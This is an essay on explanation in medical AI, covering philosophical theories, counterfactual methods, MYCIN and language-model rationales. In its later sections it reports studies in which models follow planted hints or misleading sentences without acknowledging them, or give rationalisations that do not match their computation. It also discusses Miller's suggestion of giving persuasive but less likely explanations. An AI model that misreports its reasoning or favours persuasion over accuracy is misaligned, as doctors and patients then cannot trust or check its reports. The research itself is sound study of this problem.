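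Van Fraassen also proposes standards for judging answers, though he has less confidence in this part of the theory. They include how probable A is and how strongly A favours the topic over its alternatives. For someone who knows the table of four risks and the threshold, but not this patient's inputs, "Because the patient has asthma" gets the highest mark, since every patient with asthma scores below 0.20 and goes home. "Because the patient has low oxygen" is also true, but it makes admission more likely, so it is a bad answer to why the patient went home.

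A third standard for judging an answer is whether another answer makes it irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, only because women tended to apply to departments that turned more people away. Once we know that Janet applied to history, learning that she is a woman does not change the probability that the university rejected her, so her choice of department "screens off" her sex. Similarly, if patients in intensive care died at the same rate with and without asthma, intensive care would screen off asthma when we explain why a past patient survived.

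These standards make the theory less subjective than its name suggests. The asker's interest determines the question, but not whether an answer is true or how well it favours the topic. The theory's weak point is that whoever judges an answer must set aside part of what they know, including the fact being explained. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to choose that part.

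### Contrast questions in AI

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this tradition into XAI. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His main finding was that people ask contrast questions. They want to know why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another they expected (the foil). He also found that people seldom want all the causes, and that a statistical generalisation rarely satisfies them unless it comes with a cause. Hearing that fifteen in a hundred such patients die would teach the family little about why the patient is ill.

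A foil makes the question easier to answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. A full account of the label would also have to cover its wings and eyes. The developer can also learn from the foil which part of the model the person does not understand.

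The contrast may be with another patient or another time. For example, a patient may ask why the hospital did not admit them this time, when it admitted them with the same illness two years ago. Their asthma does not explain the difference, because they had it both times. The explanation is that the hospital has since started to use the model.

But people often leave the foil unsaid. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), a paper on fitting explanations to the user, points out that this becomes a problem once there are more than two possible outcomes. A program that reads chest X-rays might report pneumonia to a doctor who expected heart failure, or to one who expected a tumour, and the features that rule out heart failure may not rule out a tumour. The program can ask the doctor for the foil or try to predict it. Not everyone agrees that there is always a foil. Miller reports that the philosophers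 Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions come from plain curiosity and call for an unbroken causal story.

### An explanation, but not the one requested

Ploug and Holm apply the pragmatic view to patients. People explain what a word means, how a machine works, why someone acted and why an apparent wrong should be excused, and what counts as a good explanation differs in each case. Ploug and Holm infer that there must be as many kinds of "explainability" as kinds of explanation. Calling a system explainable without saying which kind invites confusion. A patient who asks for one kind of explanation and receives another has been given an explanation, but not the one they requested.

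They give the example of a patient who asks why the hospital used a contrast agent, an injected substance that shows up on ultrasound, for their scan. A professional might reply that the substance reflects sound strongly and so reveals blood flow, which is often higher in diseased tissue. That answers the question as worded, but the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctors suspect cancer, or what the side effects are.

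Patients may have different questions about a model's advice. Ploug and Holm describe some who want to know how certain a diagnosis is, some who are surprised because they expected a different one, and others who suspect that something went wrong. A list of influential inputs may help each of them a little. The suspicious patient may also need to know who developed the system and whether anyone tested it for bias, and may really want a way to contest the result.

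Ploug and Holm write that most AI systems "are not contrastive", because they work upwards from the data to a classification without explicitly comparing possible outcomes. They also hold that current methods mostly describe which inputs matter to the system in general, and do not explain why the output was X rather than Y in a particular case.

They are right about one thing. A doctor who decides between pneumonia and heart failure asks which of them better explains the fever, the cough and the shadow on the X-ray. A typical classifier contains no such step. But a network that chooses among diagnoses usually computes a score s for each and converts the scores into probabilities p, so that for any two diagnoses

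log(p_X / p_Y) = s_X − s_Y

An engineer can ask which parts of this patient's image raised s_X above s_Y, which is a contrast question about one case. LIME, which Ploug and Holm offer as an example of a general method, was built to explain single predictions. Mattioli and colleagues list counterfactual and example-based methods among those that explain why a model predicted A and not B. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) define a contrastive explanation exactly, as a smallest set of inputs that could change the prediction if only those inputs changed. For the patient sent home, that set contains only asthma.

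The claim holds if the patient wants to know why the evidence favours one disease over another, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can get an answer to "why X and not Y" from a classifier. That question can be about the model or about the patient's body. The words, topic and contrast class are the same in both cases, but the relevance relation R is different.

### The nearest case with a different outcome

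The main technical counterpart of the pragmatic view is the counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have had to differ for the prediction to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that rejects a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without being told anything about the model's weights.

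To find such a statement, a computer searches for the input closest to the real one that produces the desired output. During training, the fitting procedure keeps the patients' records fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the procedure adjusts the patient. If x is the patient's real input, x′ an altered one and y′ the desired score, Wachter and colleagues solve

arg min over x′, max over μ, of μ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

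The first term penalizes missing the desired score, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the altered patient is from the real one. In practice, the computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising μ until the altered patient's score is close enough to y′.

For the pneumonia patient, let y′ be 0.25, the only score in the table that leads to admission, and let d be the number of inputs changed.

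| Change to the patient | d | Score | Total if μ = 50 | Total if μ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| No asthma | 1 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Normal oxygen | 1 | 0.06 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| No asthma and normal oxygen | 2 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

While μ is below 100, leaving the patient's record unchanged and accepting the wrong score gives the lowest loss. Above 100, removing the asthma does, and the resulting explanation is "Without asthma, this patient would have scored 0.25, and the hospital would have admitted them."

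Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warns against treating an answer to a counterfactual question as an answer to a contrast question. The answer to "Why home rather than hospital?" is a fact, such as that the patient has asthma, while the answer to "What would have led to admission?" is a hypothetical. The two are easy to confuse because they often draw on the same input, as they do here.

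Wachter and colleagues say a person might want an explanation in order to understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. The statement about asthma works well for understanding and contesting the decision, because it shows the doctor which part of the model is wrong. It doesn't help the patient get a different result, because the patient can't change the fact that they have asthma.

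In a medical test of the method, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate diabetes risk from eight inputs and asked what would give each person a score of 0.5. For one person, the method found that the score would be 0.51 if their insulin level two hours after a test drink were 154.3. This result describes the network and does not mean that changing someone's insulin would change their risk of diabetes, because the method treats the inputs as independent, whereas insulin and blood glucose affect each other in the body. Wachter and colleagues say that doctors choosing a treatment might need counterfactuals from an accurate causal model, which is much harder to build.

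### Why there are usually several

The pneumonia model admits only one kind of patient, so only one change leads to admission. Suppose the hospital adds a third yes-or-no input, confusion, which doubles the risk. The patient is not confused, so they still score 0.15. Changing either asthma or confusion alone would now lead to admission, because the patient would score 0.25 without asthma and 0.30 with confusion.

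Both statements are true and both change one input, so the optimisation cannot rank one above the other. But the doctor checking the decision needs to hear about the asthma. The family about to take the patient home would do better to hear about the confusion, because they would then know that the hospital would admit the patient if this symptom appeared.

Ignatiev and colleagues discuss a formal definition that avoids the choice by listing every nearest case. For example, the hospital would have admitted the patient if they had not had asthma or if they had been confused. With many inputs, the list can become too long for a computer to compile.

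With real measurements, even "nearest" is unclear. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that inputs on different scales are rarely comparable, so there is no natural way to decide how many years of age equal one point of oxygen saturation. Wachter and colleagues show how much this matters with a model that predicts law students' grades. They asked what would give an average predicted result to a student with a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. When they measured distance by adding up squared differences, the nearest answer was an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, far outside the normal range. When they divided each difference by the typical spread of that input, the answer was an exam score of 34.9 with the grade average unchanged.

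Researchers have proposed many further criteria, such as changing few inputs or staying close to realistic cases. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that each criterion has several definitions, so different methods return different valid answers for the same case. The provider therefore has some freedom to choose which answer to give. A hospital that wanted to hide the fault in its model could truthfully tell everyone about confusion and never mention asthma.

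*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a computer discards every counterfactual that another one beats on some criterion and matches on the rest. The user then chooses among those left. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) would involve the affected person earlier, by letting them ask for several counterfactuals, starting from their own suspicions. It argues that no procedure can generate the one counterfactual that a person needs to contest a decision. For example, a rejected job applicant may learn that a PhD would have got them the job, which is true but irrelevant to whether the employer treated them unfairly. Letting people ask suits those who already have a suspicion, but a patient who has never heard that asthma matters to the model would not know to ask about it.

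A true counterfactual can also mislead someone who infers too much from it. The loan applicant who hears that £45,000 would have been enough will assume that £50,000 would be too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such natural readings can be invalid for complex models, and proposes that the provider state which reading is valid for its model. Ignatiev and colleagues offer a mathematical remedy, a "conjunctive" counterfactual that specifies which inputs must change and which must stay the same, and guarantees the new prediction whatever values the other inputs take. They computed such guarantees for ensembles of decision trees and neural networks.

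### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, objected that the pragmatic theory counts too many things as explanations. They argued that if the person asking may choose any relation R as the test of relevance, then for any two true statements there is a context in which one is the only explanation of the other. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe Kitcher and Salmon's example. The topic is that President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class contains the other days of that year, and R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer.

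Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen had already ruled this out when he wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science limits the candidate factors, and the asker's interest then determines which of them are relevant. Astrology is not accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question.

This answers the example, but Kitcher and Salmon thought that any such limit would conflict with van Fraassen's view that accepting a theory means believing only that it fits what people can observe. If relevance is a real feature of the world that theories get right or wrong, theories have to do more than fit observations. Lloyd and Anderson respond that people can find out which relations are objective only through their best theories. They accept that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding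 astrology therefore ought not to reject the question about Kennedy. Páez, who is sympathetic to a pragmatic approach, still thinks that van Fraassen's theory lacks objectivity.

The limit is easier to set when the question is about a model's computation. Someone who took R to be correlation might accept "because the patient carries an inhaler", since people with asthma often carry inhalers. But the model has no input for inhalers, so an engineer can reject the answer without consulting any theory of lung disease. When the question is about the illness itself, the doctor has to rely on what medical experts currently accept, which may be wrong.

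### Satisfying answers that are false

A person can be satisfied with a false answer, such as the claim that asthma strains the lungs and so raised this patient's score. Van Fraassen does not endorse such answers, since he holds that anyone who gives an answer claims it is true. But he rules an answer out only when accepted background knowledge contradicts it, and a doctor who has never seen the table of risks knows nothing that contradicts this one.

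Some writers are willing to put other aims ahead of accuracy. Miller suggests that a system trying to win a person's trust may sometimes do better to give a more convincing explanation, even if it is less likely. He recognises that the system and the person then have different goals. By Passmore's standard such an explanation fails, because the person who wanted to know why still doesn't know.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) make a more careful proposal: language models should give practitioners explanations that draw on medical knowledge and the patient's situation, and should put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive algorithmic detail where appropriate. They based the design partly on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. They contrast the question XAI tries to answer, "How did the algorithm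 decide?", with their own, "Why does this make sense?" They say that designers must still ensure that the explanations are faithful. However, their question presupposes that the recommendation makes sense. Sending home a patient with low oxygen and asthma is dangerous, but a language model asked why it makes sense could write a fluent paragraph defending it.

The natural reply is that understanding has to rest on truth. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who imagines believing that vandals burned down his house when faulty wiring caused the fire. Even if the belief satisfied him, he would not understand why the house burned down.

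Páez thinks such simple cases prove too little. An engineer can use Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false, and it would be odd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. A subway map distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, and these distortions help passengers understand the network better. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods" and says a model can be "true enough" for a purpose if it departs from the truth only where that does not matter. Páez concludes that XAI should aim at understanding and use simplified models of a black box when no true explanation is available.

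He overstates the difficulty when he argues that the complexity and randomness of neural networks make true causal explanations of their decisions impossible. Much of the randomness occurs during training, and Ploug and Holm point out that a locked model always gives the same output for the same input. An engineer can trace every step, but no doctor could use the trace. Mattioli and colleagues make the more defensible claim that an explanation people can understand will only be approximately correct.

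Some philosophers allow an explanation to contain errors as long as its central claims are true. A subway map meets this condition because it shows the right lines, stations and connections. Suppose a neural network multiplies a patient's risk score by between 0.58 and 0.62 if the patient has asthma, depending on other inputs. "Asthma cuts the score by two fifths" can be off by two percentage points, but correcting it would not change what a doctor does. "Asthma raises the score" is about as short and much more plausible, but it gets the direction of the effect wrong, and the direction is what would have made the doctor question the score.

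Which claims are central depends on the question, so a simplification that is safe for one person may not be safe for another. The subway map helps a rider change trains but can mislead someone who wants to know whether two stations are within walking distance. Páez therefore asks that a simplified model be as faithful to the original as possible and come with a full statement of its limits. For the pneumonia patient, one of those limits is that "asthma lowers the score" is true of the score but doesn't describe what asthma does to infected lungs.

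## Explanation as medical reasons for the diagnosis

A doctor who asks a colleague why they diagnosed pneumonia expects to hear about the patient, not about a calculation. The colleague might say that the patient has a fever and a cough, that the lower right lung crackles, and that the X-ray shows a shadow in the same place. They might add that bacteria have probably filled that part of the lung with fluid, which would account for the patient's low oxygen. Heart failure can also make the lungs crackle, but it usually affects both sides and doesn't cause a fever.

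Some researchers think that an explanation of a machine's diagnosis should also give medical reasons. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the explanations physicians give one another from those teachers give students and from the formal explanations of science, and focuses on the first. Medical reasons help the doctor decide what to do, since antibiotics treat bacterial infections but not heart failure. The doctor can also dispute them, for example by pointing out that a shadow on the X-ray was already there last year. A faithful account of a computation may not include such reasons, as researchers found with one of the first medical AI programs.

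### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Researchers at Stanford built the program MYCIN in the 1970s. A doctor answered its questions about a patient with a severe infection, and it worked out which bacteria were likely and recommended antibiotics. Its builders wrote its rules by hand from what physicians told them, rather than having it learn from data. According to Holzinger and colleagues, it never entered routine clinical use.

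Its explanations began as a debugging command that displayed the rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, reports that the team realised the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, also expected doctors to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

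In one session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient is a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The doctor types WHY, and the program displays that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY leads to the question of whether the patient has received steroids. A third brings up the underlying rule that if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids and there is only circumstantial evidence, then *E. coli* and two other bacteria are possible causes. These answers are faithful because they list the rules the program was using and the order in which it linked them.

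William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, tried to use the same explanations to teach medical students and was surprised by how little they accomplished. In 1983, he wrote that this was because the rules left out the medical knowledge that justified them. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* illustrates this with the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

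For a child of seven, the complete trace is that the patient is seven, seven is less than eight, and so the program does not prescribe tetracycline. It leaves out no step of the computation, but a student who reads it still won't know what age has to do with the drug. Clancey fills in the missing chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change → don't give the drug

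MYCIN contained none of these intermediate steps, because it could reach the right conclusion without them. Clancey (1993) recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what every word of the rule meant but still did not understand why it was correct. A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to tell when to break it, for example by weighing stained teeth against a life-threatening infection that no other available drug will treat.

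Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a given goal in the order people had entered them. If a doctor asked why it considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might be that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

Clancey wrote a program that restated the evidence in 40 meningitis rules as steps in the course of an infection. For a rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. This explanation is much closer to what a colleague would say. But there was no obvious point at which to stop explaining, since the tetracycline chain could continue down to chemical bonding. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches concepts they already have, so even medical reasons depend partly on the audience.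 A satisfying explanation could also be false. Students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria "eating" the glucose, an explanation that biologists had discredited.

He also found that physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. They diagnosed largely by learned associations, then used causal arguments to check that everything fitted. So the reasons a doctor gives for a diagnosis may not describe how the doctor reached it.

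### Causability and justification

Holzinger and colleagues introduced "causability" for what explanations like MYCIN's lack. They use "explainability" for methods that highlight the parts of a model that contributed to a prediction. Causability is the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding, effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily, in a specified context of use. They based the concept on usability, so researchers would have to study people as well as the model to measure it.

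In the pneumonia example, the product 0.10 × 2.5 × 0.6 is as explainable as a prediction can be, but its causability is low because a doctor who reads it learns nothing about what is happening in the patient's lungs. Holzinger and colleagues say that one can measure the causability of a machine's explanation only if the explanation is based on a causal model or someone has mapped it onto one, and most learned models provide neither. The factor of 0.6, for example, combines the effect of asthma with that of intensive care.

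Causability cannot replace faithfulness, however. The false claim that asthma raised this patient's score would probably do well with doctors for satisfaction.

Ethicists, like Freiesleben and König, distinguish explaining a decision from justifying it, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) holds that justification matters more. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, long before anyone knew how it worked. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, add that today's patient needs the doctor to have enough justification to act, while causal understanding mostly helps future patients by allowing researchers to improve care. Both papers argue that good evidence of results can often justify an action without a causal account.

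"Asthma lowered the score" explains why the hospital sent the patient home. It would be a medical reason for that decision only if asthma made it safer for the patient to be at home, but asthma makes it less safe.

| Statement | What it describes | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.15. | The model | Neither home nor hospital |
| Past patients with asthma went to intensive care. | The records | Distrusting the score |
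| Asthma narrows the airways of someone already short of oxygen. | The patient | Admission |

A justification can also depend on what the patient values. Wanting to be with their family might be a good reason for a dying patient with the same score to go home.

Medical reasons also have to use medical words in a sense the doctor knows. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. Most left out urine output, the part of the standard definition that best predicts how the patient will do. A doctor who reads that a patient will develop "acute kidney injury" cannot decide what to do without knowing which definition the developers used.

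### How a language model writes a rationale

Language models now give answers like a colleague's. Developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The trained model writes by repeating that prediction, each time based on all the text so far. It writes intermediate steps before its conclusion if a user asks it to think step by step, or if its developers have trained it to do so by rewarding correct answers. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Steps that give reasons for a diagnosis form a rationale.

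Many recent models produce a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response with its own rationale. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that the companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a doctor usually sees only the response.

A model's rationales read like medical reasons because people wrote much of its training text to give medical reasons. Textbooks and case reports list findings, describe mechanisms and reject alternatives, and a model that predicts such text well will do the same. It can do so without describing its own computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that they know of no evidence that training a model to give better answers also makes its explanations more faithful.

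The written steps can affect the answer, because the model uses them when it generates the conclusion. But a network performs many computations in parallel, and some can contribute to the answer without appearing in the text. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network did something like looking up the sum of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

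Many developers nevertheless treat the rationale as a record of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, with additional checks on the medical ones. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made a central claim that depended on the rationale being faithful to that computation.

### Tests of what drove the answer

A rationale can be complete and medically correct even if it did not cause the answer, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore change something and check whether the answer and the rationale change with it.

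In a common version of this test, researchers add a hint to the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 downloadable reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without hints of six kinds, such as a suggested answer from the user. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. By a simpler keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A 2025 study with the same kinds of hint had found acknowledgement rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The exact figures are uncertain, because three ways of classifying Young's cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

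*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each quoting a finding from the question. The researchers then hid the quoted findings one at a time and asked again. Only about 10 per cent of these deletions changed the answer.

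That figure is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray, a good doctor will diagnose pneumonia even without hearing about the fever. The fever can be a real reason for the diagnosis without being necessary for it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that hiding one finding at a time underestimates the findings' combined influence. They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly.

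Their hint test is more convincing. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the same questions. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. A subtler cue, in which the correct answer to every example question was B, had misled older models but had almost no effect on these models.

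Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the medical content of questions instead. In one case they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and a small model still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the eleven models whose rationales they could read, 72.9 per cent of such edits left the answer unchanged and did not appear in the rationale. Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5 per cent of the edits they reviewed, so the problem is how often the rationale omitted the new detail, rather than the unchanged answers. The models were mostly small, so the 72.9 per cent figure may not hold for the largest ones.

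A doctor's mistaken diagnosis can be copied from one hospital note to the next until it reads like established history. To test how models respond to this kind of error, Linzmayer and Elhadad added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a fabricated clinical claim or a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4, the commercial model they tested, chose the wrong option 21 per cent of the time after a fabricated claim and 49 per cent of the time after a bare assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87 per cent of its responses did not mention the assertion, and 61 per cent of those gave the wrong option. Reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence more often, 81 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of sentence.

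Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to all the hint tests. They argue that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text must leave out most of what a network does. When they let models generate more text, the share of rationales that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the rationale even when the rationale doesn't mention it.

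Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar when they took unfinished traces from a small model that had been misled by a sentence it never mentioned, and attached them to the original question without that sentence. The more of the trace they included, the more likely the model was to give the wrong answer. The text therefore helped cause the answer, but a doctor reading it could not have found the source of the error. This omission matters to the doctor whether it is called unfaithful or incomplete, because they would need to check the missing sentence.

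### Checking the argument against the patient

Barez and colleagues call a rationale a rationalisation if the model wrote it to fit an answer it had reached in some other way. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because of a watermark that one hospital puts on its X-rays, but gives a shadow in the lower right lung as its reason. The doctor will trust the model for its skill at finding shadows, even though it did not use that skill to make the diagnosis.

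Others reply that an argument is good or bad regardless of what produced it. If the shadow is there and the patient has a fever, those are reasons to diagnose pneumonia even if the model never used them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on decisions made with AI advice, holds that for a single isolated decision, a person's ability to verify the explanation matters more than its faithfulness. People in medicine already tolerate something similar from the experts Clancey studied, who reached a diagnosis by association and argued for it afterwards. Barez and colleagues answer that people in critical fields can be cross-examined against independent evidence, while developers often present rationales without that check.

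The reply is right when the reader can check the reasons given. A doctor can listen to the lung, look at the X-ray and take the patient's temperature, and knows enough medicine to judge whether the results favour pneumonia over heart failure. The diagnosis then rests on the good evidence that the rationale led the doctor to, rather than on the model.

But a physician cannot check every claim by examining the patient. A language model asked to explain the score of 0.15 might write that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and so get treatment sooner. This sounds like a medical reason and could be true of some patients, but examining this patient would not show whether it explains the lower death rate. A patient reading the same text at home has even less information to judge it by. In a small comparison by Afolabi and colleagues, lay people rated the three models' answers about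 equally good, although physicians saw clear differences.

A rationale can also mislead by leaving something out. One that recommends sending the patient home might correctly mention normal blood pressure, a clear mind and no other serious illness, but omit the low oxygen. A doctor who checked every stated finding would find no error. To notice the gap, they would have to assess the patient independently, which takes the time the program was supposed to save. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts that some explanations may take too much effort to verify.

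The reply also covers only one decision at a time. A hospital deciding whether to use the model for its next thousand patients needs to know about the watermark, and a sound argument about one patient's lungs doesn't provide evidence about it.

### Rules that a doctor can trace

One alternative is to build a program that can state only what its rules allow. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an explanation engine for dengue, malaria and influenza. An earlier program compares patients with a knowledge graph, a network of coded statements about which findings go with which diseases. The engine applies fixed rules to that program's output and records the premises, rule, conclusion and reason for each step. It can recommend a test to confirm a disease only if the test result is missing and a policy list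 permits the test.

The engine distinguishes a test that hasn't been done from a recorded result that doesn't support the disease. To test whether this mattered, Das and colleagues ran the engine on 30 patients for all three diseases, then repeated the run with some of the recorded evidence marked as missing. The recommendations changed in 20 of the 90 cases, and in 10 of those a recommendation for urgent review disappeared. They could account for every change by replaying the rules. Unlike the rationales that Xu and colleagues tested, the engine's records show which evidence the recommendation depended on.

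Das and colleagues claim only that people can audit the engine's structure, and say that its clinical correctness and usefulness need separate study. Their automatic checker caught all 450 errors they planted in the records, but it cannot check whether a rule is medically sound. The two clinicians on the team reviewed the recommendations but not the disease knowledge behind them. If a hospital record wrongly showed that someone had done a test, the engine could fail to recommend it, and the trace would show no error. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) reports the same limit for language models that cite a knowledge graph. In one of its tests, 79.5 per cent of the cited links existed in the graph, but a link's existence did not show that the medical relation was valid.

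The engine also has the gap that Clancey found in MYCIN. When it recommends an NS1 test, which looks for a protein of the dengue virus, it records as its reason that some evidence is unresolved and the test is in the catalogue. The medical reason, given elsewhere in the paper, is that the test is useful in the first seven days of illness, after which doctors should mainly rely on an antibody test. A doctor seeing a patient on the tenth day would need to know that, but would not learn it from the trace.

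## The view that tested reliability can replace explanation

A diagnostic program that gives no reasons may still be right nearly every time. Some philosophers and doctors think that a hospital with good evidence of this can do without explanations of individual predictions. In their view, the hospital needs to know how engineers tested the program, on which patients, and what happened when doctors acted on the results.

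The best-known defence comes from the philosopher Alex London, who argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on tested reliability in place of explanation. *“Just” accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) summarises him as saying that doctors cannot always explain how or why a treatment works, and that they practise well without knowing. Lithium, which steadies mood, is one of his examples. Blackman and Veerapen collect others from the literature, including paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery for obesity.

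London also thinks that trials are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain their results. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that this plausible theory was false. Doctors' own judgement is also hard to inspect, so demanding explainable models may hold machines to a stricter standard than people. And if an explainable model misses more cases than an opaque one, choosing it for its explanations will harm some patients.

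### Trusting a process

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that an explanation of an opaque program also needs to be justified. Suppose a network classifies skin cancers, and engineers build a second program to display the features the network uses, such as the size and colour of a mole. A doctor needs some reason to believe that the display describes the network accurately. If the second program is also too complex to check, the doctor is still relying on an opaque program.

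Like Rudin's case against imitations, this argument has little force when an engineer simply reruns the model itself with one input changed.

Durán and Jongsma's alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and a colleague first developed for computer simulations. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. If T means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then

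P(T | reliable process) > P(T | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

A good record is not enough by itself, because a bad model can do well by luck. The evidence for reliability should also include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results are not an artefact of the model's assumptions, and expert judgement. The inequality does not specify how reliable a model must be before a hospital uses it. Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding transparency as evidence, and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

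They do not think a trustworthy result settles what to do. If an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor trying to keep the baby safe may give antibiotics immediately, while another with the same aim may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### Doing without explanations of single cases

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued against explaining individual predictions in a 2021 paper about the "false hope" of current methods. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that the three accept that such methods can help in studying a model's general behaviour. Their objection is that, with a single patient, users often cannot tell whether the explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

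Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If a saliency map highlights a kidney, the map doesn't show whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But an entry in a health record, such as blood glucose, has a clear meaning, and a doctor may be able to judge whether it should have mattered. Asthma in the pneumonia example is an input of this kind.

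McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, ask what a doctor needs to make a defensible decision. The legal standard is reasonableness, which depends on what a similar doctor with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances, so a reasonable decision can still turn out badly.

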